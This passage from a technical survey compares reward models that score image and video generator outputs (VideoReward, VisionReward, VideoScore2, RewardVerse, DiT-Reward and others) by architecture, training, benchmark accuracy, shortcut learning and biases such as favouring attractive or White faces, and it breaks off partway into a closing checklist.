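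Their solution relies on the order in which this type of VLM processes its input. The features at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Liu and colleagues therefore arranged the input as follows:

1. The video comes first, followed by instructions for judging it.
2. A special marker for visual quality and another for motion quality come next.
3. The text prompt comes after both of them.
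4. A third marker, for text alignment, comes last.

One shared linear layer turns the features at each marker into a score. The first two scores cannot depend on the prompt because it comes after their markers, but the third can depend on both the prompt and the video.

Using separate markers instead of reading all three scores from the last token raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, barely changed it on text alignment, and lowered it on visual quality from 76.3% to 75.7%. A stronger argument for separate markers is that they completely rule out one kind of error.

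Placing the motion marker before the prompt also causes a problem when the prompt should affect the visual judgement. The instructions call for a low motion score if a video is largely static, and the critic has to apply this rule even when the user asked for a still shot. The text score can reward the still shot for following the prompt, but that gain has to outweigh the loss on motion.

### Frames and pixels

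A video critic works from a sample of frames, so the sampling determines which faults it can detect. Liu and colleagues report that more frames and higher resolution generally improved VideoReward. They settled on two frames per second at about 448 × 448 pixels, keeping each video's aspect ratio.

Sampling at a constant rate mattered most for judging motion. If a critic instead takes eight frames from every video, the frames are about half a second apart in a four-second clip and about a second apart in an eight-second clip, so a person walking at the same speed moves twice as far between frames in the longer clip. A constant rate removes this distortion but uses more tokens for longer videos. At two frames per second, a six-second clip yields 12 frames, but a flicker lasting a tenth of a second can still fall between two of them.

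### Combining several scores into one

Most methods for training a generator need a single number, so the dimension scores have to become one reward. Liu and colleagues first normalise each score using its values on the validation set, and then take the plain average:

reward = (visual quality + motion quality + text alignment) / 3

Normalising puts the three scores on a common scale, usually by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a score that typically varies by 3 points would by default have three times the influence of one that varies by 1.

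The average predicts overall preference well. In Liu and colleagues' test set of newer videos, annotators also judged each pair overall, and VideoReward's average agreed with them on 73.6% of the pairs with a clear winner. The three scores are about as accurate on their own dimensions, at 72.2% to 75.7%. For the older, short clips on which VideoReward scored 72.9%, the researchers used only the text-alignment score instead of the average, because the clips differed so much from the training videos in appearance and motion.

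Using equal weights is still a choice, because it treats visual quality, motion and text alignment as equally important. A video with normalised scores of 1.5 for visual quality, −0.5 for motion and −0.4 for text alignment averages 0.2, so it beats a video that scores 0.1 on all three. Someone who needs the prompt followed exactly would disagree with that ranking, and could give text alignment a larger weight without retraining the critic.

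### The Arena critic

Ban and colleagues use a simpler design on a much larger backbone, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B. They format each example as a conversation, with a fixed instruction, the prompt as the user's message, and the image as the reply. A special marker ends the reply, and a single linear layer turns the features at that marker into one score. Each vote produces two conversations, one per image, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares their scores. They train the critic in a single pass over the votes, so no vote is repeated, which reduces the risk of the overfitting seen with ImageReward.

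The votes cover pictures from more than 100 generators. Another risk is that if a popular generator gives its pictures slightly warmer colours, the critic could learn to reward the warmth instead of whatever made people vote for them. Ban and colleagues therefore randomly change the brightness, contrast and saturation of every training image by up to 5% and shift its hue slightly. They also add noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The label stays the same, so faint traces of colour or grain become less useful for predicting it.

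Random changes this small can only hide faint traces. If a generator learns to make its images 30% more saturated, the shift far exceeds the range of those changes, and the critic may well reward the extra saturation if voters tend to like vivid pictures.

It is also unclear how much the extra size helps when the critic is used to train a generator. Ban and colleagues trained the same generator with either the Arena critic or PickScore, adding the same two checks on whether images followed the prompt. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the win rate over the original generator was 64.2% after training with the Arena critic and 58.1% after training with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the order reversed, with 56.1% for the Arena critic and 61.1% for PickScore. Gemini's results are less independent because it was also used to choose which saved version of each generator to report.

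## Critics that answer questions, reason, or reuse the generator

A scoring head needs only one pass per output, but it gives a number without an explanation, and it starts untrained because the backbone's original training didn't involve preference scores. Some researchers instead have a VLM answer many small questions and add up the answers, some have it put its judgement into words, and others build the critic from an image generator. Each of these designs changes the compute needed to score an output.

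### A checklist with learned weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, replaced the single judgement with 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video. Each question has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. Here is a small example with three questions and made-up weights:

| Question | Made-up weight | Video A | Video B |
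|---|---|---|---|
| Is the movement smooth? | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Are the details refined? | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Is the camera stable? | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **2.0** | **1.3** |

Video A scores 0.7 higher, so the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer it is 0.67. The camera question does not affect the comparison because both videos got the same answer. If annotators had preferred B, training would lower the weight on smooth movement and raise the weight on detail.

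Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, and the researchers fine-tuned a VLM, CogVLM2, on a balanced sample of the answers. They then froze the VLM and fitted the weights to human preferences, using 44,000 image pairs and 1,795 video pairs. So few video pairs can be enough because there are only 64 weights to learn.

Anyone can look up which answers produced a score. But each weight is the same for every prompt, so a shaky camera lowers the score as much in a video of a frantic chase as in one of a still lake.

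On MonetBench, a test set the researchers built, VisionReward picked the video people preferred 72.1% of the time, with ties excluded. HPSv2, the next best critic, scored 62.5%, and VideoScore scored 54.9%. The test videos came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training videos, which probably helped its score. On GenAI-Bench, where clips last about two seconds, VisionReward scored 74.4% and PickScore, which judges only still images, scored 75.4%. VisionReward's lead on longer clips may therefore come as much from training on motion as from its checklist.

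Each score requires 61 or 64 short answers. If the VLM answers each question separately, scoring takes at least one pass through the network per question, although a program can process the video once and reuse the result. A shorter list may be enough, since Xu, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they dropped the questions with the smallest weights.

### Writing an analysis before the score

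*VideoScore* (2024) presented a critic trained on 37,600 videos that 20 raters had scored on five aspects. The critic returned only numbers. In its successor, *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write an analysis before rating the video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment and physical plausibility.

The analyses it learned from are partly synthetic. Fifteen annotators rated 27,168 videos and added brief comments. Claude 4 Sonnet was then given the frames and comments, without the ratings, and wrote a full analysis with its own ratings. The researchers kept the human rating if the two were within a point, averaged them if they were two points apart, and had the model try again if the gap was larger. Of the 14,853 ratings they checked, 14% were two points apart, so those final labels mix human and AI judgement. Another model then edited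 the analyses to fit the final ratings, so the reasons they give are plausible but may not be the annotator's.

Fine-tuning on these examples taught the critic the format. The second stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. At this stage the critic is the model under training and human labels supply the reward. For each video, it works as follows:

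1. The critic writes eight different answers, each with an analysis and three ratings.
2. An answer earns 1.0 if all three ratings match the human ones, 0.7 if one is off by a point, 0.4 if two are, and 0.1 if all three are. A larger error on any rating earns nothing.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

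If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are 1.28, 0.47, −0.34 and −1.42. Nobody grades the analysis itself, so it improves only to the extent that better analyses lead to better ratings.

*VQ-Insight* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips the written examples and trains the same VLM with GRPO throughout. Training starts with ratings of 7,000 still images, then moves to video, with 2,000 preference comparisons and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The critic receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right video and 0.1 more for an analysis of moderate length. When it learns to rate single videos, a further reward of 0.3 is meant to make it attend to motion. The critic receives this reward if its chance of answering correctly with the frames in order is more than 0.8 times its chance with them shuffled. This test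 is lenient, since a critic that is correct 50% of the time with ordered frames and 60% of the time with shuffled frames still passes. Even so, removing this reward lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.79.

On GenAI-Bench and MonetBench, VQ-Insight chose the preferred video 76.6% and 75.6% of the time. The same VLM with ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.4% and 72.1%. UnifiedReward-Think, a version of the general-purpose critic UnifiedReward that, like VQ-Insight, reasons first and was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 74.4% and 62.6%. VQ-Insight's scores were measured after a last stage that alternates between training the critic and training a generator. A frozen critic cannot have this stage, and without it VQ-Insight scored 75.1% and 73.3%.

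It is much less clear that writing the analyses itself helps. VideoScore2 reports results for its VLM fine-tuned with and without them, before any reinforcement learning. The analyses raised the rate of exact matches with human ratings from 32.2% to 39.8% on the paper's own test. But on two tests of choosing between videos, with ties counted, they lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 50.8% and from 58.6% to 52.4%. These drops matter more here because generator training mostly needs rankings. On the first of those two tests, VideoGen-RewardBench, the finished VideoScore2 model scored 51.5%, while VideoReward scored 59.7% without writing analyses. VideoReward has an advantage there because Liu and colleagues built both the critic and the test.

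Reasoning also takes the most compute. VideoScore2's training analyses are mostly 200–600 words long, and a VLM needs a pass through the network for each token it writes. A single score therefore takes hundreds of passes, although the later ones take much less compute than the first, which has to process the whole video. VQ-Insight's comparison version judges two videos at a time. It makes 45 comparisons, each with its own analysis, to find the best and worst of ten videos for a prompt.

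### Ties, and scores read from probabilities

A critic that writes whole-number ratings often gives two outputs the same score, which leaves no winner to learn from. In GRPO, if every output for a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes the training signal as vanishing when the rewards in a group are alike.

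In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B score both videos in each of 240 pairs. When the model wrote its score as a number, with decimals allowed, it gave the two videos different scores in only 58 pairs, and its average score was 4.75 out of 5. It ranked 93% of those 58 pairs correctly, but its accuracy over all 240 is about 60% if ties get half credit.

Using the probabilities behind the written rating fixes this. Before a VLM writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives video A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives video B 90% and 10%. It would most likely write 4 for both, but the probability-weighted average is 4.4 for A and 4.1 for B. With these averages as scores, the same untrained VLM gave the two videos different scores in 239 of the 240 pairs and ranked 79.5% of them correctly,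 with no extra compute.

VideoScore2 also uses probabilities, but it multiplies the most likely rating by that rating's probability. In the example, A gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and B gets 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which reverses the order, and a video that is certain to get a 3 would beat A. The formula does break ties, and compared with whole-number ratings it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 50.6% on one preference test but barely changed it on the other. The weighted average still looks like the better choice.

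### Writing the criteria first

Tang and colleagues built RewardVerse, a critic that reasons before it receives the video. It first writes a rubric for the prompt and one dimension of quality, such as lighting. The rubric has five themes, a weight for each, and tips on what to look for. RewardVerse then rates the video on each theme from 1 to 5, averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and adds up the five ratings using the rubric's weights. Unlike VisionReward's weights, the rubric's weights can change with the prompt.

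Rubrics alone did not make the untrained VLM a better judge. They nearly doubled the spread of its scores, but accuracy on the 240 pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. The improvement came from training, which used just 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of 16 dimensions:

- In the first stage, the critic scores videos using fixed rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. GRPO rewards it for scoring the preferred video higher, and an extra loss pulls the gap between the two scores towards the gap between the human ratings.
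- In the second stage, the critic writes several rubrics for each prompt, and GRPO rewards those that best separate the preferred video from the other. The scoring role now trains only on the human gaps, since otherwise it could earn more reward simply by exaggerating every difference.

After training, RewardVerse's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.53 over the 16 dimensions, compared with 0.44 for the same VLM trained on the same pairs without a rubric. On the visual-quality part of VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties excluded, RewardVerse was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for VisionReward and 75.6% for VideoReward. This is a strong result for 480 training pairs, since VideoReward was trained on 182,000 pairs and tested on its own benchmark.

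The researchers also used each critic's visual-quality score to train Wan-2.2, an open video generator. On VBench, a set of automatic measures, the two critics gave nearly the same improvement in image quality, from 0.640 to 0.653 with RewardVerse and to 0.648 with VideoReward. The text-related measures rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse but fell to 0.392 with VideoReward. One possible reason is that VideoReward's visual-quality score cannot depend on the prompt, while RewardVerse takes the prompt as input.

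RewardVerse should take much less computation than a critic that writes an analysis of every video. Its rubric depends only on the prompt and the dimension, so one rubric can serve every output in a group. Each video then needs only a short line of five ratings. Ban and colleagues also use rubrics, but as separate rewards added to a preference score.

### One word, and larger critics

A critic can use the probability of a single token as its score. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show a VLM the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and ask whether the second image is better. The score is the probability that the next token is "yes". They argue that the VLM's original training prepared it to predict the next token, whereas a scoring head was not part of that training.

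They also trained the critic on written reasons from a stronger VLM, placed either before or after the verdict. When training a generator, they use the verdict-first format so the critic can stop after one token. The reasons still help because learning to produce them changes the critic's weights. Adding reasons to the training of an 8-billion-parameter critic raised the trained generator's score from 81.6 to 83.6 out of 100 in a human evaluation of whether images show what the prompt asked for.

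The critic scores each image in one pass, but that pass must also include a reference image. To find good references, the researchers generate up to 16 images per prompt in advance and have the critic compare them. Using the two worst of 16 as references instead of the two best lowered the generator's score from 83.6 to 80.6.

The main experiment varied the size of the critic. The last two columns give the human-checked score of two image generators after training, which started at 67.0 and 74.1:

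| Critic parameters | Accuracy on public preference pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

For Seedream, ByteDance's own generator, the largest critic produced a gain of 10.7 points and the smallest produced less than one. For FLUX, the smallest critic produced more than half of the largest one's gain. In video, people compared the trained generator with the original, and the trained generator's share of wins minus its share of losses rose from 28% with the smallest critic to 49% with the largest.

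The critic's size seems to matter far more than the "yes" token. At 8 billion parameters, a critic with an ordinary scoring head brought Seedream to 80.7. Switching to the probability of "yes" for a single image gave 81.0, and adding reference images gave 81.6. On FLUX, the same three setups gave 70.8, 71.6 and 73.0, a somewhat larger gain for the new design. A team with enough compute for a larger critic could therefore keep the scoring head and still get most of the benefit. However, a pass through 26 billion parameters takes roughly 26 times as much arithmetic as a pass through 1 billion.

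### Building the critic from the generator

An image generator has to represent objects, lighting and composition to draw them, so its network may also be useful for judging pictures. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open generator with about 8 billion parameters, into a critic. It gives the generator the prompt and a nearly finished image, takes the features from four of the network's 38 layers, averages each layer's features over the image, and passes the result to a small scoring head. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

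A critic that reuses the generator can work directly on compressed latents. A critic built on a VLM needs the decoder to turn each latent into pixels, and then has to encode those pixels into its own representation. Both steps are unnecessary if the critic shares a latent space with the generator being trained.

The critic needs a little noise because the network was trained on noisy latents, and a perfectly clean one is unlike its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore add noise using the rectified flow formula given earlier, with t = 0.005, so the input is 99.5% image and 0.5% noise. Much more noise would remove the fine detail that the critic should judge. The noise is also random, so the same image can get slightly different scores, which is another reason to keep it small. Liu and colleagues' latent version of VideoReward, by contrast, has to work with heavy noise because it steers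 videos that are still being generated.

DiT-Reward trained on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean:

| Test set | HPSv3 | DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| HPSv2's collection | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| HPSv3's collection | 76.9% | 77.6% |

The gains are small, and the one on Pick-a-Pic is doubtful. Yang and colleagues measured 65.1% for the released HPSv3, but Ma and colleagues had reported 72.8%, well above DiT-Reward. The results suggest that a generator's network is about as good a starting point as a VLM. Most of its value still comes from adapting the whole network. Accuracy on HPSv3's collection was 72.3% when Yang and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and trained only the head.

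The two critics differ more when used to train a generator. The researchers used each to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with GRPO and had GPT-5 rate the images out of 10 at 18 points during training. GPT-5's ratings averaged 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the untrained generator. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were 7.02 with DiT-Reward, 6.61 with HPSv3 and 6.53 for the untrained generator. DiT-Reward's images looked more realistic and detailed, while HPSv3's followed the prompt slightly better late in training, but no people judged these images.

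DiT-Reward took 54 milliseconds to score a 512 × 512 latent on one GPU, compared with 89 for HPSv3, and each used about 16 GB of memory. Starting from pixels, DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds and 27 GB, so it is faster than HPSv3 only for generators that share its latent space. Even then, the time saved is a modest part of a training run, because generating each image took ten steps through a network of the same size.

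Scoring latents might also make a critic easier to exploit. The CoRe researchers thought it was partly why their video generator collapsed so quickly. With DiT-Reward, which also scores latents, visible reward hacking appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, roughly when it did with HPSv3, which scores pixels. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether latent critics are easier to exploit, but scoring latents evidently doesn't always cause a rapid collapse.

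## Testing a critic before freezing it

The comparison of HPSv3 and DiT-Reward suggests that two critics with nearly the same preference accuracy can lead to generators of different quality. Preference accuracy is still the test to run first, because it takes little compute and a critic that fails it needs no further testing. A critic that passes may still misidentify what an image shows, score images by which generator made them instead of by their quality, or give low scores to exactly what the user asked for.

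### New prompts, new generators and ties

Test pairs should come from prompts that are not in the critic's training data. Splitting the pairs at random is not enough, because one prompt often supplies several pairs and the same output can end up in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues held back 13,000 pairs whose prompts appear nowhere in VideoReward's training data.

The test should also include newer generators. Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench for this, with about 26,500 pairs from another group's collection of prompts and recent videos. With ties left out, VideoReward scored 73.6% on these pairs and VideoScore scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

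Li, He and colleagues (2026) later re-ran the same benchmark in *IsoVRBench* and got a higher result for VideoScore, 61.1%. Their figures for VideoReward and VisionReward are within two points of the originals. VideoScore returns five separate scores, so the two teams may have combined them differently. It again did much better on old clips, at 70.4%.

Detecting a smaller difference in accuracy between critics takes more test pairs. At about 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points with 21,000 pairs, 1.4 points with 1,000 and 4.6 points with 100. Two critics that differ by one point on 1,000 pairs are effectively tied.

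Accuracy without ties measures only how well a critic ranks pairs with a clear winner. Accuracy with ties also measures whether a small gap in score means a small difference in quality. With ties, VideoReward scored 61.3% overall, compared with 41.9% for random scores. Both kinds of accuracy are useful. On visual quality, for example, VisionReward picked the winner in 59.0% of the pairs that had one. With ties included, it scored 47.4%, no better than random scores for visual quality, so the size of its score gaps did not help identify ties.

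Some ties come from the critic itself. Li and colleagues found that LiFT, another video critic, produced only ten distinct scores and tied on 61% of the pairs in their benchmark. VisionReward tied on 21%. If ties count as errors, VisionReward ranks seventh of nine critics, with 58.0% accuracy. If they are dropped, it ranks second, with 71.3%. Giving each tie half credit, the average result of a coin flip, seems the fairest rule and puts VisionReward between 68% and 69%.

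### Harder pairs of images

For still images, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 pairs from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Nine VLMs first judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the remaining pairs, and the researchers dropped about half because the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. On the final pairs, annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time.

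| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained critic | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | Trained critic | 54.7% |
| PickScore | Trained critic | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | Trained critic | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted VLM | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted VLM | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted VLM | 74.4% |

These scores are not comparable with the 73.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench, because the filter removed the pairs that VLMs find easy. The filter probably also lowered GPT-5's score more than Gemini 3 Pro's, because GPT-5 was one of the nine models used for filtering and Gemini 3 Pro was not. But it doesn't explain why critics from 2023 score so close to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that those critics were trained on output from much weaker generators than the ones in the test.

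Hu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is. Seven prompted VLMs each picked the best of eight outputs, and the correlation between their benchmark accuracy and the quality of their picks was above 0.8. The researchers did not repeat this test with trained critics or in reinforcement learning, where the generator has far more opportunity to exploit a critic's mistakes.

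### One image, two prompts

Two images can differ in style, sharpness and content, so a critic can choose the right one based on style or sharpness alone. Su and colleagues at Stanford therefore gave critics a single image with two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. A critic passes if it scores the image higher with the correct prompt.

Several existing tests of visual understanding have been converted to this format. In Winoground, the two captions contain the same elements in different arrangements, such as a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. Other tests change a position, an attribute or a count. Random guessing scores 50% on all of them.

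| Model | Human preferences (ImageReward test set) | Visual understanding (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, no preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

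The three critics from 2023 scored close to chance on Winoground and on positions. HPSv3 did better, but on Winoground it scored 16.6 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues name as HPSv3's base model. They scored the base model by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and taking the probability of "Yes".

That comparison may overstate the loss, because Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as HPSv3's backbone. In a cleaner comparison, training Qwen3-2B, a small VLM, on ImageReward's preference pairs raised its preference accuracy by 11 points but lowered its average on the visual tests by 7. SmolVLM2, which is from a different model family, also lost about 7 points on those tests.

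The test compares scores across prompts, which ordinary preference pairs don't teach a critic to do. A critic could therefore fail the test and still rank the images for each prompt correctly. It is safer to treat a low test score as a warning, and then check the critic on two images for one prompt.

### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues first tried gentler training. Updating fewer layers, or using small LoRA matrices, preserved a little more visual ability but somewhat lowered preference accuracy. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones improved neither. Training the probability of "Yes" instead of a scoring head preserved most of the visual ability, but preference accuracy was about two points lower.

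Their remedy, CrossPairs, was to change the data. They added training pairs in the same format as the test, with one image, a correct prompt and an incorrect one, and trained on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. To see why this helps, think of a score as the sum of two parts, one for how good the image looks and one for how well it matches the prompt. Suppose an image of two cups earns 1.2 for looks, 0.6 for matching "two cups" and 0.1 for matching "three cups". The difference between its two scores is

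(1.2 + 0.6) − (1.2 + 0.1) = 0.5

When a training comparison pairs one image with two prompts, the image's looks affect both scores equally, so the critic can reduce its loss only by getting better at judging how well the image matches each prompt. With two different images, it can often reduce the loss by rewarding the prettier one.

The researchers made 37,444 of these pairs from existing datasets, without new images or human labels. They swapped attributes between objects, reversed relations such as left and right, and changed counts by one. The training mixture was 24% these pairs and 76% ImageReward's preference pairs. The new critic kept its preference accuracy of 66.3% and recovered nearly all the visual ability of the untrained VLM. Its accuracy also rose from 62.4% to 68.0% on a different test, in which people had marked which of two generated images better matched one prompt, so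 the gain is not limited to comparisons across prompts.

The researchers then used the critic with image generators and measured the results on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. When critics chose the best of several images, the new critic's picks scored 4.0 points higher on average than those of rival critics. When critics supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, its average lead was 5.5 points. Its lead over the strongest rival was smaller. With 50 images to choose from, the new critic's picks scored 64.5% against the rival's 62.4% for the generator SD-Turbo, and 78.1% against 75.7% for FLUX.1-Schnell.

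The most important comparison is with the critic trained without CrossPairs, which had the same preference accuracy on ImageReward's test set. The two critics gave fairly similar results when choosing among finished images, but very different results in reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds with the CrossPairs critic, while with the other critic it fell from about 46% at round 10 to 39% at round 50. GenEval measures much the same skills that CrossPairs teach, so the test favours the CrossPairs critic, and the only check on the images' appearance was an automatic score. Still, the result is strong evidence that preference accuracy alone is not enough to choose a critic for reinforcement learning.

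### One change at a time in a video

For video, Li and colleagues keep the prompt the same and change the video. They start with a clip from Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, a large open generator, and make a worse version of it with one of eight edits. Because they already know which clip is worse, they need people only to confirm that viewers notice the difference. IsoVRBench contains 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each edit. In the table, ties count as errors, and the figures for people come from 45 pairs per edit.

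| Edit | How the worse video differs | Best of nine critics | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments play in a different order | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frame Hold | 8–12 frames each freeze until the next | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | One attribute in the prompt changed | 78.9% | 98% |
| Reduced Steps | 8 generation steps instead of 50 | 80.5% | 84% |
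| Aligned Weak Gen | A weaker generator continues the first frame | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | A weaker generator makes the whole clip | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A smaller generator makes the whole clip | 81.6% | 100% |

Shuffling hardly affects the individual frames, so a critic has to use their order to notice anything wrong. VideoReward was the most accurate learned critic on shuffled clips, at 60.8%, and no other passed 58% even with ties dropped. PickScore, which scores frames separately, had the highest accuracy on Weak Gen (5B) but only 45.0% on shuffled clips. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, reached only 58.9% on them, so preference training is not the only cause of the difficulty.

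The number of frames is not the main problem either. Li and colleagues repeated the test with between 4 and 48 frames per clip. Going from four frames to the most each model could handle raised accuracy on shuffled clips by only 1.5 points on average across the nine critics and two prompted VLMs. VideoReward was an exception, gaining 16.9 points to reach 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 got worse. Extra frames helped more with frozen frames, where VideoReward reached 82.3%. Training on pairs like these does teach critics to detect shuffling.

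A generator is unlikely to produce shuffled segments, so VideoReward's 60.8% does not predict how often it will be wrong during training. But a critic that is barely sensitive to the order of events also has little basis for penalising a video in which a glass shatters before it hits the floor. Eight of the nine critics also lost between 7 and 14 points when the edit was weaker, with the worse video given 16 generation steps instead of 8. A generator's outputs for one prompt may differ even less than that, so a critic should be tested on weak edits as well as obvious ones.

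### Recognising the generator

Critics that do poorly on shuffled clips can still do well on published benchmarks. Across the nine critics, Li and colleagues found no reliable correlation between accuracy on shuffled clips and accuracy on any of five benchmarks. One reason is that video preference benchmarks pair clips from generators of very different quality. In VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons, while EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%.

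To measure how much this matters, the researchers built a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators, not their videos. For each pairing, it finds which generator won more often in four-fifths of the data, then predicts that this generator will win every time in the remaining fifth.

| Benchmark | Generator names only | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4% | 73.2% |
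| GenAI-Bench | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0, human labels | 78.2% | 50.6% |

A critic could therefore do well on these benchmarks by learning what each generator's videos typically look like. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 80% of comparisons. A critic that identifies A's videos by their style and always ranks them higher is right 80% of the time, but it does no better than chance when both videos come from A. During training, both videos usually come from one generator, so this shortcut is useless there.

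The predictor's success shows that these benchmarks can't distinguish good judgement from recognising the generator. It does not prove that any critic takes the shortcut, because better generators make better videos, and a critic that judged quality well would favour them too. Li and colleagues argue that VideoReward inherited a ranking of generators from its training data, but their evidence is weak. It comes from four generators, and they count CogVideo as part of the training data, although it is not among the 12 training generators that Liu and colleagues list.

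The relevant figure for choosing a critic is its accuracy on pairs of outputs from the same generator. Hu and colleagues measured prompted VLMs on both same-generator and different-generator pairs in their text-to-image test. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Part of the drop must occur because outputs from the same generator are closer in quality.

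### Dark pictures, sad faces and plain ones

A critic trained on many people's choices learns something like their average taste, which is a problem when a prompt asks for the opposite. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a VLM to rewrite 300 image captions so that they requested qualities annotators normally mark down, such as poor lighting or low detail. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then scored both against the rewritten version. They counted as correct the image that the same VLM judged the better match, and human ratings agreed strongly with its judgments.

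CLIP and BLIP, which have had no preference training, scored a picture made for the prompt above a prettier one made for a different prompt 91.3% and 96.5% of the time. PickScore did so 85.1% of the time, ImageReward 76.2%, and HPSv3 only 38.1%. HPSv3 also did poorly with emotions. Given a prompt for an angry face, it scored the angry version of a picture above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

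Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt requested the effect. Some of this gap may have other causes, since the photographs come from a 2012 collection and the clean images come from a recent generator.

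This bias can carry over into a generator. DanceFlux, a version of the image generator FLUX trained with rewards from HPSv2.1 and CLIP, produced happy faces on request but mostly failed to produce angry, frightened or sad ones. Guo and colleagues accept that such critics work as their builders intended. To the objection that a default most people like is a sensible design choice, they reply that an explicit request should override it. That seems right for any critic that receives the prompt, because otherwise the generator learns to ignore part of what users ask for.

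A related bias affects images of faces, and it starts with the people who supply the labels. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference.

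The researchers then edited 100 face photographs, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the results with the prompt "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), but ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's labelling instructions, which stress fidelity, a close match to the prompt and harmlessness, may explain the difference. If so, careful instructions can reduce this bias before training begins.

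Race and gender also affect scores. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest when the images differed mainly in the race or gender presentation of the person shown. Optimising images to raise these critics' scores turned varied subjects into White ones, and optimising against critics also made images more sexualised. A team can test for such effects by changing only a detail the prompt leaves open and checking whether the score changes.

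### A short checklist

- Hold out whole prompts, include generators newer than those in the training data, and measure accuracy with and without ties.
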